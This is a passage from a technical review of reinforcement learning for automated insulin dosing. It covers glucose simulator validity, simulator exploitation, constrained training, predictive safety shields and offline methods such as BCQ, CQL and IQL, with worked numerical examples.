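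*In Silico Head-to-Head Comparison of Insulin Glargine 300 U/mL and Insulin Degludec* describes the acceptance more broadly, as also covering glucose sensors and certain other insulin treatments, including modified forms of insulin. Under either description, a policy that does well in the simulator has passed the equivalent of an animal test and still needs a human trial.

### Simglucose and its 30 patients

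Most learning papers replace the full simulator with simglucose, an open-source Python reimplementation that has 10 adults, 10 adolescents and 10 children. They do so in large part for convenience. *Shortcomings in the Evaluation of Blood Glucose Forecasting* explains that the proprietary version requires users to build their algorithm inside a block of Simulink, an engineering program, whereas most machine-learning software runs in Python. The commercial version 3.2 also comes with only 30 patients by default, according to *Efficient Closed Loop Simulation of Do-It-Yourself Artificial Pancreas Systems*.

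The simglucose documentation describes the program as an implementation of the 2008 version, so it presumably lacks the 2013 improvements at low glucose. In 2008 the FDA reviewed the UVA/Padova developers' own software, not simglucose. A paper that cites the FDA's acceptance for a policy trained in simglucose is relying on a review of a different program, for a different purpose.

Thirty patients are also too few to reveal rare problems. If a policy is unsafe for one patient in twenty, a random set of 10 adults would include no such patient about 60% of the time, compared with less than 1% for a random set of 100. Every group that uses simglucose has the same 30 patients, so agreement between papers is weak evidence of how a policy would perform on other patients.

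### Simulated and real glucose compared

Visentin was the first to test the simulator systematically against people with type 1 diabetes, using data from 24 adults who each had dinner and breakfast in hospital on two occasions, giving 96 glucose traces. For each trace, Visentin gave all 100 virtual adults the same meal and insulin as the real person, then compared the real trace with the virtual glucose curve that fitted it best.

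| Measure | Real patients | 2013 version | 2008 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average glucose (mg/dL) | 157 | 157 | 156 |
| Time above 180 mg/dL | 33.9% | 33.4% | 32.7% |
| Time below 70 mg/dL | 4.0% | 6.2% | 2.5% |
| Episodes of low glucose | 37 | 32 | 19 |
| Low readings matched acceptably | – | 86.4% | 40.7% |

"Acceptably" here means that the simulated value was either accurate or wrong in a way that would do no clinical harm. In the normal and high ranges, both versions matched at least 99% of readings by this standard. The 2008 version failed in the low range, which matters most for safety, producing about half as many episodes of low glucose as the real patients had. The 2013 version was much better, though it overestimated the time spent with low glucose.

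Even the good results are weaker evidence than they look. Visentin chose the best match among 100 virtual adults after seeing the real curve. This shows that the virtual adults cover the range of behavior in these patients, but not that anyone could have picked the right one in advance. Each trace also lasted hours rather than weeks. The doses came from a person's own therapy or an existing controller, so the comparison did not test the unusual doses that a learner may try.

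Pompa and colleagues fitted the UVA/Padova, Hovorka and Sorensen models to one healthy person's glucose after a drink containing 100 grams of glucose. The UVA/Padova model needed ten adjustable parameters to fit the curve well, and the statistical uncertainty of each was larger than its estimate, so very different sets of parameters could have produced much the same curve. The close fit to one drink also did not carry over to a full day. When Pompa and colleagues simulated the same drink and the same insulin three times in one day, glucose in this model fell lower each time, eventually below 36 mg/dL.

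### What the simulator leaves out

The equations represent a meal by its carbohydrate alone, so a slice of pizza and a glass of juice with equal carbohydrate are the same input, even though fat and protein slow digestion and can raise glucose hours later. The equations also omit exercise, which can lower glucose both during the activity and overnight, and stress and illness, which usually raise the need for insulin, sometimes for days.

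Later work fills some of these gaps. *A statistical virtual patient population for the glucoregulatory system in type 1 diabetes* (2019) presents a separate set of virtual patients with an exercise model. The 2018 version of UVA/Padova adds changes in insulin sensitivity over the day, but the evidence for this is thin. Visentin derived seven daily patterns from 20 patients. On average, the patients were less sensitive to insulin at breakfast than at lunch or dinner, but the difference was not statistically significant. In another group of 47 patients, sensitivity varied from meal to meal without any common pattern. The model covers a single day, so it leaves out slower changes, such as those during an infection or a growth spurt.

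Human behavior is harder to simulate than physiology. Real patients forget to announce meals, misjudge carbohydrate, take an extra bolus out of frustration, and disconnect the pump to swim. Researchers can simulate some of this by adding random errors to the meal announcements, but they must decide in advance which mistakes people make and how often. The recent GlucoSim benchmark by Kwon and colleagues includes simulated patients who follow only some of the advice they receive.

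Real patients also change their behavior in response to the controller, while the virtual patients keep to their meal schedule whatever happens. Someone who has had two bad lows in a week may start eating before bed or underreport carbohydrate to avoid another, and the policy was not trained on a patient who does this.

### How a learner exploits a simulator's errors

Training in a simulator rewards any behavior that scores well, even if it does so only because the equations are wrong. The 2008 version is clearly open to this problem. Extra insulin shortens the time that glucose is high but causes more lows. If the simulator produces only half of those lows, the learner receives the full benefit and half the penalty, so it will tend to dose more aggressively than is safe. More training does not correct the mistake, because every new simulated day repeats it.

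Fixed insulin sensitivity can cause a similar error. When a virtual patient responds to each dose the same way every time, a policy can aim close to the lower glucose limit without crossing it, so it doesn't need a safety margin in training. Suppose it has learned to correct 200 mg/dL to 100. On a day when a real person is 30% more sensitive, the same dose lowers glucose to 70, and a slightly larger difference causes hypoglycemia.

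A learner also visits parts of the model that nobody has compared with data. Pompa and colleagues note that at high insulin levels the equation for the liver's glucose output gives a negative value, which is impossible. With their values, this happens when the delayed insulin signal is about 160 pmol/L above its fasting level. Reaching that level would take roughly three units an hour on top of the basal rate for many hours. A clinician would hardly ever do this to a patient, but a learner exploring at random might. Setting a floor at zero can fix this fault, but others may be less visible, and the high scores they produce look like good control.

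Choosing the policy with the best simulated score makes the problem worse, even if no single error is large. If 100 policies are equally good for real patients, and a simulator misjudges each one's time in range by a random amount with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, the policy with the highest simulated score will be overrated by about 7.5 points on average. Training a neural network effectively searches through far more than 100 policies, though many of them are similar and share the same errors. A PID controller has only three constants to tune, so it can adapt much less to the simulator's peculiarities. Comparing the two in the simulator therefore tends to favor the network.

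Testing the chosen policy in the same simulator cannot expose this. New random meals and sensor noise help rule out luck, but the faulty equations stay the same. New virtual patients are a harder test, and Kwon and colleagues found that policies that stayed within safety limits during training often violated them on unseen patients. However, those patients also came from a single simulator. Learning from recorded doses has the same problem when both the records and the final test come from simulated patients, as in Emerson and colleagues' experiments.

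A second simulator with different equations is a better check, because a policy is less likely to exploit the same error in both. Simulators can disagree widely. In Pompa and colleagues' comparison, the Hovorka model needed an insulin bolus of about 2.3 units to reproduce the healthy person's curve, while UVA/Padova and Sorensen needed about 8. Part of the gap arose because the fitting procedure could offset a larger dose with lower insulin sensitivity. Still, a policy that works in only one of these models has probably learned features specific to that model rather than how diabetes behaves.

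A failure in simulation is therefore stronger evidence than a success. A policy that causes frequent hypoglycemia in UVA/Padova should not be used on patients unless someone can trace the problem to a known fault in the model. If a policy causes no hypoglycemia, it may be safe, or it may be exploiting a weakness in the model's equations. Kovatchev and colleagues recommended the simulator mainly for testing extreme situations and ruling out bad controllers, and it is well suited to that. Reinforcement learning is a more demanding use because the simulator must also supply every example the policy learns from.

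### Why sepsis has no equivalent

Sepsis has no simulator as well established as the UVA/Padova model. In type 1 diabetes, one hormone is missing, one measurement captures most of the short-term result, and researchers can study the response to a meal under controlled conditions. Sepsis can start from many different infections and affects the heart, blood vessels, lungs and kidneys at once. Two patients with the same blood pressure may need opposite treatment. Researchers cannot ethically induce sepsis in volunteers to measure their response to different doses, and experts still disagree about how much fluid to give.

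Some researchers instead train a neural network on intensive-care records to predict a patient's next state, and use the network as a simulator. But doctors give the strongest drugs to the sickest patients, so the network may wrongly predict that those drugs lead to death, and a policy trained in the simulator would then learn to withhold them.

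## Constraints during training and safety checks on each dose

A learner that only maximizes reward will cause harm whenever doing so increases its total reward. Researchers therefore train it with a limit on the average harm its policy may cause, and when the policy is in use, they check each dose before the patient receives it.

### Constrained training

A *constrained Markov decision process* gives the learner a second score, a cost *c* that measures harm, and sets a limit *d* on its expected total:

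maximize E[r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + …] subject to E[c₀ + γ·c₁ + γ²·c₂ + …] ≤ d

E is the average over all sources of randomness, including meals, sensor noise and the policy's choices. Kwon and colleagues, for instance, use a cost that rises as glucose moves outside the target range, and rises faster below the range than above it. The cost of a steady reading of 40 mg/dL is almost seven times that of a steady 250 mg/dL.

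The *Lagrangian method* turns the limit into a price. The learner maximizes

expected return − λ · (expected cost − d)

and after each batch of experience adjusts the price λ:

λ ← max(0, λ + η · (measured cost − d))

If the limit is 100 and the step size η is 0.01, a batch with an average cost of 140 raises λ by 0.4. Each extra unit of cost must then bring 0.4 more reward than before to be worthwhile. If the average cost falls below 100, λ decreases. The designer chooses how much harm is tolerable, and the algorithm finds the exchange rate between harm and benefit, which the designer would have to guess when using a fixed penalty.

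The Lagrangian method finds a suitable λ by exceeding the safety limit. If λ starts near zero, early policies are trained with almost no penalty for harm, and the penalty rises only after harm has exceeded the limit. This is harmless in a simulator. *Constrained policy optimization* (CPO) is safer because it changes the policy in small steps, each chosen so that the predicted harm stays within the limit. The prediction is only approximate, though, and like the Lagrangian method's limit, it applies to average harm.

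Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026) observe in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* that most theoretical guarantees for constrained learning hold only after training has converged, or only in expectation. Their algorithm stays safe at every step with high probability, but it requires starting states known to be safe and a known limit on how fast safety can change from one state to the next. For insulin, this would mean that if one unit is known to leave a person's glucose at 110 mg/dL or higher, and each further unit lowers it by at most 60 mg/dL, the learner could try 1.5 units, because glucose would stay at 80 mg/dL or higher. The algorithm also enters a state only if it can get back to one already known to be safe. Murali and colleagues tested it on grid worlds and Martian terrain, where a rover can reverse. A pump cannot remove insulin it has delivered,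 and a person's sensitivity to insulin changes from day to day, so a dose that was safe before may not be safe again.

### Average harm and individual harm

A limit on expected cost does not restrict how that cost is distributed among patients. For example, a policy for 100 patients might have a limit of 4% on average time below range. If 95 of them spend 2% of the time below 70 mg/dL and the other five spend 40%, the average is 3.9%. The policy meets the limit even though five patients have low glucose for more than nine hours a day.

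Averaging over time hides harm in the same way. Seven hours under 40 mg/dL in one night could kill a patient, but they make up only 0.97% of a 30-day month. A patient with no other lows that month would still meet the usual adult goals for time below 70 and 54 mg/dL.

One remedy is to limit the cost that actually occurs at each decision. Dragazis and Pacchiano (2026), in *Safety by Design*, require it to stay below a threshold τ with probability at least 1 − δ. They study drug doses whose effects become both larger and less predictable as the dose rises. A dose is acceptable if

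g · (m + κ · √(2 ln(1/δ))) ≤ τ

where g is the strength of the dose from 0 to 1, m is the patient's expected toxicity at full strength, and κ bounds the random variation. With m = 1, κ = 0.5 and τ = 1, a limit on expected toxicity allows the full dose. If toxicity may exceed the threshold only 1% of the time, the bracket comes to about 2.5, and the dose can have only 40% of full strength. In their experiments this rule led to far fewer violations than limits on expected cost. However, the method treats each decision as separate, so it has no way to represent insulin left over from an earlier dose. It also assumes that a dose of zero is always safe, which is not true for long in type 1 diabetes.

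Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, define a treatment as harming a patient if that patient would have done better on a reference treatment, even if the treatment is better on average. The *harm rate* is the share of such patients among those in the same state. In their invented example, four patients receive surgery or medication at each of two stages. Surgery at both stages gives the highest total outcome, 30, but in half of the cases the patient would have done better on medication. Surgery followed by medication gives 29 and lowers the harm rate to a quarter. The method maximizes the outcome minus β times the harm rate. In this example, the second plan scores higher once β is above half a point per harmed patient.

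Nobody can observe the harm rate directly, because a patient who has surgery does not also receive the medication in its place. Li and colleagues estimate it from the average and spread of outcomes under each treatment, together with an assumed correlation ρ between one patient's two possible outcomes. Suppose a treatment is better by 5 points on average, and outcomes have a standard deviation of 10 under both treatments. Their formula gives a harm rate of 13% if the correlation is 0.9 and 36% if it is zero. The correlation cannot be estimated from the data, so Li and colleagues recommend trying a range of values. A simulator can run the same virtual patient twice with different doses and compare the outcomes directly, but the result is only as accurate as the simulator's equations.

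### Learning from a controller

Untrained policies cause the most harm, so some groups let an existing controller guide early training. In *A Blood Glucose Control Framework Based on Reinforcement Learning*, Lim, Lee and colleagues (2021) used a PID controller to guide a soft actor-critic learner at first. They added a *safe actor* that could suspend insulin or give extra, and aimed for fast online learning without the many failed runs that other methods need. Results in the UVA/Padova simulator were comparable with those of PID control. This is a modest success, since patients have little reason to switch to a learner that only matches its guide, but it suggests that a learner can get through early training without starting from random doses.

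PID control, which serves as the guide, was the most common basis for commercial systems when Fox and colleagues reviewed them, but they note that without safety modifications it can deliver too much insulin and cause low blood glucose. A learner that copies it closely will also have this fault.

Model predictive control (MPC) can also serve as the teacher. *MPC-guided Imitation Learning of Neural Network Policies for the Artificial Pancreas* (2020) trained a neural network to imitate the doses MPC chose. The network computes each dose directly from its inputs, so the device doesn't have to estimate the patient's hidden state and solve an optimization problem at every reading. The best version kept virtual patients in the safe range 8.4 to 11.75% longer than MPC that had to estimate the state. It also generalized better to virtual patients with unfamiliar parameters, where MPC's performance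 declined.

A conservative policy can also stay in place permanently. *Personalised Insulin Adjustment with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a system that adjusts a person's insulin settings between updates. For the setting that determines mealtime doses, it uses a weighted sum of a learned recommendation and a cautious one. When glucose measures are in range, the learned recommendation gets a weight of zero. Combining the two dampens a bad learned recommendation but doesn't block it. If the learned policy recommends a 40% increase, the cautious policy recommends no increase, and each has a weight of one half, the patient still gets 20% more insulin.

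### Shields

A *shield* acts at the moment of dosing, whatever the policy learned in training. The simplest is a fixed rule that stops insulin when glucose falls below a threshold. *Deep reinforcement learning for Type 1 Diabetes* (2025) combines such a rule with a pair of learned controllers and insulin bounds chosen for each patient. Across ten virtual adults, time in the target glucose range was 69.3%, compared with 61.7% for a single learned controller. This gain is for the whole design, so it is unclear how much the stopping rule contributed.

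Stopping insulin is the strongest action a pump can take against low glucose, so a shield that waits until glucose is low often acts too late. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019) uses a backup controller that only stops insulin, and shows that a backup can also make the learner itself safer. A deliberately undertrained network controlling basal insulin without the backup reached an unrecoverable state in all 1,000 test runs. After retraining within the architecture, it never did so in runs from the same starting points, still without the backup. The simulation let the controller observe the patient's full state, which no real pump can do.

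Predictive shields try to act before the excess insulin is in the body. The one that Kwon and colleagues built works on a policy that assigns a probability to each combination of bolus and meal:

1. It takes the few bolus sizes that the policy considers most likely and pairs each with every available meal size.
2. A separate model forecasts glucose for each pair over up to two hours.
3. The shield finds the lowest and highest point of each forecast.
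4. It flags any pair whose lowest point is under 80 mg/dL, or whose highest point is above an upper threshold set somewhat below 180.
5. It reduces the probability of the flagged pairs, and the policy chooses from the adjusted probabilities.

Suppose glucose is at 150 mg/dL and insulin from an earlier bolus is still active. The policy gives a 90% probability to one more unit and 10% to none. The shield flags the extra unit because glucose is forecast to fall to 74 with it, compared with 110 without it. The shield then subtracts a constant of 5, 10 or 15, depending on tuning, from the logarithm of the extra unit's probability. A constant of 5 lowers the chance of giving the unit from 90% to about 6%, and a constant of 10 lowers it to 0.04%.

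The shield applies some fixed rules in addition to its forecast. When glucose is below 60 mg/dL, it blocks insulin and recommends rescue carbohydrate, typically 15 grams. A pump cannot deliver carbohydrate, so this depends on a person who is awake and has food at hand.

### Margins for forecast error

A forecast can be wrong, so the shield needs a safety margin. Kwon and colleagues use a fixed one, 10 mg/dL above the clinical limit of 70. *Integrating Neural Differential Forecasting with Safe Reinforcement Learning for Blood Glucose Regulation* (Liu, Zhang and Zhou, 2025) sets the margin from the model's recent errors, a technique known as *conformal calibration*. Its controller, TSODE, records the errors in past forecasts, finds a margin that would have covered about 98% of them, and subtracts it from the new forecast, a weighted average of predicted glucose over the next half hour. The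 result must be at least 120 mg/dL. If the margin is 20, a dose with a forecast of 150 passes, but one with a forecast of 135 fails. When a dose fails, TSODE searches between zero and the proposed dose for the largest one that passes.

A second test limits how fast glucose may fall. As printed, it adds the margin for error to the predicted slope, although a cautious test would subtract it, so worse forecasts make the test easier to pass. This may only be a misprint. TSODE also skips the forecast tests when glucose is high and rising, which is when a controller is most likely to give several large doses in a row. Fixed caps on active insulin and late-night doses still apply.

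On three virtual adults, TSODE kept glucose in range 87.9% of the time, with 6.1% of the time below 70 mg/dL. This misses the clinical goal of less than 4% but is much better than the result for the PID controller in the same test, which left glucose below 70 for 10 to 25% of the time. The PID controller was probably a weak baseline. Its target was about 120 mg/dL, but glucose averaged between 96 and 110, so it must have been steadily giving too much insulin.

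Glucose can be low 6% of the time despite the test's 2% error budget because the test covers only the next 30 minutes, before the insulin peaks. A dose can therefore pass easily and still cause a low later. Calibration also depends on future errors being similar to past ones. The controller had 30 days of warm-up before its 14-day evaluation, but it would have no such record on a person's first day or on the first day of a fever.

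### Trained on one patient, tested on nine

Kwon and colleagues ran the broadest test so far of whether constraints learned in training protect other patients. Their simulator, GlucoSim, extends the UVA/Padova equations to type 2 diabetes, with and without an insulin pump. In type 2 diabetes, the body still makes some insulin but responds to it poorly. The program recommends boluses and meals, while basal insulin stays fixed.

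Kwon and colleagues trained eight constrained algorithms, including CPO and several Lagrangian methods. For each diabetes type and each of three age groups, they trained every algorithm on a single virtual patient for five million steps, or about 47 simulated years. They then tested the policies, with no further training, for seven days at a time on the other nine patients in the group.

CPO's time in range fell from 87.3% on the training patients to 76.7% on the new ones, and its average risk index rose from 4.1 to 5.7. Six other algorithms showed the same pattern, with time in range falling by 8 to 13 percentage points. All seven met the benchmark's safety standard (over 80% in range and a risk index under 5) on the training patients, but none met it on the new ones. The eighth, projection-based constrained policy optimization (PCPO), never learned to control glucose, and its time in range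 stayed below 40%.

The constraints did fail, but the setup made this likely, since the policy was trained on only one patient and nothing in that training taught it to allow for differences between patients. Kwon and colleagues defend the choice on the grounds that data from real patients are scarce. A simulator could train the policy on many virtual patients at once, which would probably make the drop smaller.

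Adding the predictive shield changed time in range by these amounts, in percentage points:

| Algorithm | Type 1 | Type 2 with pump | Type 2 without pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | +4.7 | +13.5 | +5.2 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | +8.1 | +14.2 | +4.5 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | +5.8 | +4.1 | +0.7 |
| RCPO | +6.9 | +12.7 | +0.9 |
| CRPO | +7.8 | +8.0 | +11.8 |
| FOCOPS | +3.1 | +3.5 | +5.4 |
| CUP | −0.2 | +4.2 | +3.7 |
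| PCPO | −0.1 | +2.0 | +2.9 |

The gains average 4.5 points for type 1, 7.8 for type 2 with a pump, and 4.4 for type 2 without one. Kwon and colleagues report a higher average for type 1, 6.1 points, which is close to the column's average if the two algorithms that got slightly worse are excluded. The largest gain in the last column, for CRPO, has a reported spread of zero, which suggests that it comes from a single run.

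In type 2 diabetes without a pump, three algorithms increased time in range but also made glucose more variable. The coefficient of variation (standard deviation divided by the mean) rose by 4 to 5 percentage points, which Kwon and colleagues attribute to rescue meals that push glucose up sharply. The shield also depends on the underlying policy because it only adjusts the probabilities that policy supplies. It could therefore do little for PCPO, whose favored doses were mostly bad.

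The shield kept some of its benefit when simulated patients followed only half of the recommendations, adding 1.9 to 5 points. But for each algorithm and level of compliance, Kwon and colleagues reported whichever of four penalty strengths gave the most time in range, which makes the result look better.

Forecasting made the simulations take 30 to 40 times as long. The slowdown is unlikely to matter with five minutes between decisions, though a pump's processor is much weaker than the servers that ran the simulations.

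### When fixed rules did worse

Kwon and colleagues also tested a shield with fixed rules like those in commercial pumps. It blocks boluses when glucose is under 100 mg/dL and falling, orders rescue carbohydrate below 70, and forces a correction above 250 if less than two units of insulin are active. In type 1 diabetes the two best-known algorithms did as follows:

| Algorithm and shield | Time in range | Low-glucose events | High-glucose events | Risk index |
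|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO, no shield | 81.7% | 12.4% | 0.3% | 4.8 |
| CPO, fixed rules | 82.7% | 1.8% | 7.1% | 6.0 |
| CPO, predictive | 86.9% | 5.5% | 0.2% | 3.2 |
| PPO-Lagrangian, no shield | 78.7% | 13.3% | 2.0% | 5.5 |
| PPO-Lagrangian, fixed rules | 73.2% | 3.5% | 14.2% | 9.4 |
| PPO-Lagrangian, predictive | 85.8% | 4.0% | 2.4% | 3.9 |

The fixed rules can cause a cycle in which a forced correction pushes glucose too low, the low triggers rescue carbohydrate, and the carbohydrate sends glucose high again. For PPO-Lagrangian, the risk index was 70% higher with the shield than without it.

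The predictive shield, which relies on forecasting, did better than fixed rules on time in range and overall risk, and Kwon and colleagues conclude that forecasting is the better approach. But in type 1 diabetes, the fixed rules produced fewer low-glucose events for all eight algorithms, often by a wide margin. Someone who lives alone and no longer notices when their glucose is low might reasonably give lows more weight than the risk index does, and choose the fixed rules.

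### The safety theorem

Kwon and colleagues call a forecaster (ε, α)-reliable if, with probability at least 1 − α, it never overestimates glucose by more than ε during the forecast window. They prove that if their shield uses such a forecaster and permits only actions whose forecast stays at or above 70 + ε, true glucose stays out of the low range (below 70) with probability at least 1 − α. For example, with ε = 10, a permitted forecast never goes below 80, so true glucose never goes below 70 if the forecast is at most 10 too high.

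The proof is correct, so the guarantee depends on whether its condition holds for a new patient. Kwon and colleagues chose the margin of 10 mg/dL because it is about twice the forecaster's typical error of 4.4 in their main accuracy test. On unseen patients with type 1 diabetes, the average error was larger than the margin even after the forecaster adapted to each person's recent data. It was 12.8 mg/dL for adults, 16.3 for adolescents and 30 for children. If the errors in each group followed a bell curve centered on zero, about 27% of forecasts for adults and 40% for children would be more than 10 mg/dL too high at any given moment. The theorem would then guarantee an adult at most a 73% chance of avoiding a low in each window.

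Overestimates are also more common among the doses that pass, because a dangerous dose gets through the check when its forecast is too high. An error rate averaged over all doses would therefore understate the risk for permitted doses.

The theorem also assumes that the patient receives a permitted action, whereas the shield only makes flagged actions less likely. If a badly trained policy gives a dangerous dose a 99.9% probability, a penalty of 5 lowers that to only 87%, a penalty of 10 to 4%, and a penalty of 15 to 0.03%. The shield never forecasts the effects of boluses outside the policy's short list, so penalizing every dose on the list shifts probability towards unchecked doses. A separate rule discourages large boluses while glucose is between 70 and 180, which limits this risk in that range.

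The forecast check is switched off between 60 and 80 mg/dL because Kwon and colleagues found that near the boundary it overreacted to small amounts of noise and kept recommending rescue carbohydrate. It also could not distinguish good actions from bad ones at 75 mg/dL, for example, because every forecast would start below 80 and be flagged. Someone at 75 and falling therefore depends on the learned policy, although GlucoSim itself rejects any bolus when the sensor reads below 70. Read literally, the rule has the same weakness at high glucose. At 220 mg/dL every forecast starts above the upper threshold, so all candidate actions get the same penalty, even a correction that would later cause a low.

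Even with a reliable forecaster, the guarantee covers only one window. Suppose α is 1% and each window lasts two hours, so there are twelve windows in a day. If the windows are independent, the chance of at least one low is 11.4% each day (1 − 0.99¹²) and 57% each week. Most of these lows would be mild, since the limit is 70 mg/dL. To bring the daily chance down to 1%, α would have to be about 0.08%.

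In practice, failures in different windows are correlated. If the forecaster overestimates glucose at noon because the person has become more sensitive to insulin, it will probably overestimate it again at two o'clock. Depending on how strongly failures cluster, a 1% chance of failure per window can mean anything from a 1% to a 12% chance per day. Clustering lowers the chance of failure on an average day, but it concentrates the lows on certain days and in the patients whose glucose the forecaster predicts least accurately.

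## Learning a dosing policy from recorded treatment

Offline learning avoids trial and error during training, but the records show only what happened after the doses the behaviour policy chose. To improve on that policy, the learner has to estimate the value of doses that are rare or missing in the records, and ordinary Q-learning tends to set some of these estimates far too high.

### How a missing dose comes to look best

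Suppose one person's records contain many moments with glucose at 220 mg/dL and no active insulin. The controller gave no insulin at 70% of these moments, two units at the other 30%, and never four units. The learner's estimates for the two recorded choices are correct, at −500 for no insulin and −300 for two units. With a correction factor of 50 mg/dL per unit, two units lower glucose to 120 mg/dL, while four lower it to 20 mg/dL, which could kill the person. Suppose the true value of four units is −2,000.

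The Bellman update compares all doses, so the learner also needs a value for four units, which its neural network estimates from the values of the other doses. Two units scored 200 points better than none. If the network extrapolates linearly, it estimates that four units would score another 200 points better, at −100. The update takes the maximum, so it then selects four units as the best dose.

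Training passes the error back to earlier readings. Suppose the step that led to this state had a reward of −20. Its value should be −20 + 0.99 × (−300) = −317, but the learner computes −20 + 0.99 × (−100) = −119. The error shrinks by only 1% with each step back, so with a reading every three minutes, a state one hour earlier on the same path is still overrated by about 164 points. The learner may then favor doses that let glucose climb to 220, because it overestimates the value of reaching that level.

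*Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) calls this *extrapolation error*. The estimates can be too low or too high, but taking the maximum favours those that are too high. If ten doses have the same true value, and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with mean zero and a standard deviation of 50, the highest estimate is about 77 points too high on average.

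### Why more training does not correct it

An online learner with the same wrong estimate would give the four units and correct its estimate from the outcome. If each overdose brings a return of −2,000 and the learning rate is 0.1, the first moves the estimate from −100 to −290 and the second to −461, after which the learner prefers two units. In a simulator, overrating unknown actions can even help, because it leads the learner to try them.

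An offline learner never gets this correction, because no record contains a four-unit dose and so no update compares that estimate with an outcome. Repeated training on the same records does not help, nor does adding more records from the same controller.

Fujimoto and colleagues used a simulated one-legged robot to show how much it matters whether an algorithm chooses the actions it learns from. They trained two copies of one algorithm side by side on identical data, but only one copy chose the robot's actions. The other did much worse in every trial, and its value estimates were unstable. They also trained the algorithm on a million steps from an expert policy. It soon switched from the expert's actions to others whose value it overestimated, and it failed to learn the task. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) found a similar problem in Atari video games,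 where existing methods did worse than the policy that had produced their data.

### Copying the records

*Behavioural cloning* avoids the problem by ignoring rewards. It trains the policy π to reproduce the recorded action a in each state s:

minimize E[(π(s) − a)²]

In the example, this gives 0.6 units, the average of the recorded doses, although the controller never gave that amount. A version that chooses from a fixed list of doses would give zero units, the most common choice. Both doses are far below four units, but neither method identifies two units as the better dose.

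Cloning is therefore only about as good as the treatment it copies. *Expert or not?* (2025) notes that it can do poorly when the records mix expert and irrelevant behavior. Suppose one evening's record shows a good correction after dinner and then a badly managed night, while another shows a poor correction and then a well-managed night. Cloning copies all four decisions, but a method with a Q-function can identify the two good ones and combine them.

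### Restricting the choice of dose

*Batch-constrained Q-learning* (BCQ), which Fujimoto and colleagues introduced, takes the maximum only over actions that the records contain in the next state:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · (r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)), with (s′, a′) in the records

In the example, the learner compares no insulin with two units, picks two, and passes that dose's value of −300 back to earlier readings. When doses vary continuously, exact matches are too rare, so BCQ trains one network to propose doses like the recorded ones and another to adjust each proposal by at most Φ. It then picks the adjusted dose with the highest estimated value. BCQ is close to cloning with a single proposal and no adjustment, and close to ordinary Q-learning with many proposals and unlimited adjustment. If Φ is half a unit, BCQ can choose 2.5 units in the example, because the straight line gives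 that dose an estimated value of −250.

BCQ rules out any treatment that is very different from those in the records, even one that would work better. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that the exact version does at least as well as the behaviour policy from any recorded state, but their proof assumes that each action always has the same result. The same insulin dose has different results on different days, so a few lucky records can make a bad dose look good.

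*TD3+BC* takes TD3, an established online algorithm, and adds a cloning term. Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, wrote the objective as:

maximize E[λ · Q(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)²]

The first term favors doses with a high estimated value, and the second favors doses close to the recorded one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes the method as useful for teaching because this one line shows the central trade-off in offline learning. TD3 also trains two Q-functions and uses the lower estimate, which reduces overestimation of dose values before the cloning term has any effect.

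The weight λ is a constant, normally 2.5, divided by the average size of the Q-values, which is 440 in the example. The method assumes that actions run from −1 to 1, so doses from zero to four units are rescaled to that range. The best compromise is 1.7 units with a constant of 2.5, 1.1 units with a constant of 1, and 2.4 units with a constant of 4. On simulated robots, Fujimoto and Gu found little difference between constants of 2 and 3, but worse performance on some tasks at 1 or 4.

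TD3+BC sets no hard limit on how far the policy can move from the recorded doses, so a steep enough error in the Q-function can still push it beyond them. The cloning term also pulls the policy towards bad recorded doses as strongly as towards good ones.

### Changing the value estimates

*Conservative Q-learning* (CQL) leaves the choice of dose free and lowers the estimates instead. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add a penalty to the usual training error:

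minimize α · E[log Σ exp Q(s, a′) − Q(s, a)] + ½ · E[(Q(s, a) − Bellman target)²]

The sum runs over all possible doses a′, and a is the recorded dose. The logarithm of the sum is close to the largest Q-value in that state, so the penalty lowers the Q-value of whichever dose looks best and raises the Q-values of the recorded doses. Here α is the strength of the penalty, not the learning rate.

At first, four units has the highest estimated value, but no recorded outcomes support that estimate, so the penalty lowers it. Once it drops below the estimate for two units, the penalty acts mainly on two units, but the recorded outcomes push that estimate back up. If each dose has its own adjustable estimate and α is 30, the estimates settle at −370 for two units and −470 for no insulin, so the learner chooses two units.

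CQL's downward push on the estimate for four units fades once that estimate is slightly below the best one. The estimate may stop at around −380, although the true value is −2,000. The policy then avoids the fatal dose, even though the estimate greatly understates the harm. This fits Kumar and colleagues' proof that, with a strong enough penalty, the estimated value of the *policy* is no higher than its true value, as −370 is below −300. The estimates for individual doses can still be too high.

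CQL's caution can make it reject a better treatment because clinicians seldom used it. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) shows that the underestimate grows as the learned policy π departs from the behaviour policy π_β, in proportion to Σ (π − π_β)² / π_β. In the example, this sum is (1 − 0.3)²/0.3 + (0 − 0.7)²/0.7 = 2.33, and multiplying it by 30 gives the 70 points by which CQL underrates two units. If the controller had given two units only 3% of the time, the learner would have chosen no insulin with the same multiplier.

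*Implicit Q-learning* (IQL) never asks for the value of an unrecorded dose. Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, train a separate function V(s) to approximate the value of the best recorded actions in a state:

1. Fit V by minimizing E[w · (Q(s, a) − V(s))²]. The weight w is τ when Q is above V and 1 − τ when it is below.
2. Fit Q(s, a) to the target r + γ · V(s′).
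3. Train the policy to copy recorded actions, with each one weighted by exp(β · (Q(s, a) − V(s))).

With τ at 0.5, V is the average of the recorded values, which is −440 in the example. V rises to −341 at τ = 0.9 and to −305 at τ = 0.99, close to the −300 of the best recorded dose. It can never reach the −100 that misled ordinary Q-learning. With τ at 0.9 and β at 0.01, the policy gives two units 76% of the time and nothing otherwise. With β at 0, it gives two units 30% of the time, as the controller did.

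Fitting Q separately matters because insulin's effects vary. Step 2 averages over the readings that followed a dose, so one lucky outcome does not by itself make a dose look good. In IQL, the best recorded action limits the estimated value of every state, so the method can combine good decisions from different records but cannot learn to recommend a dose that nobody gave.

With the settings above, the methods compare as follows:

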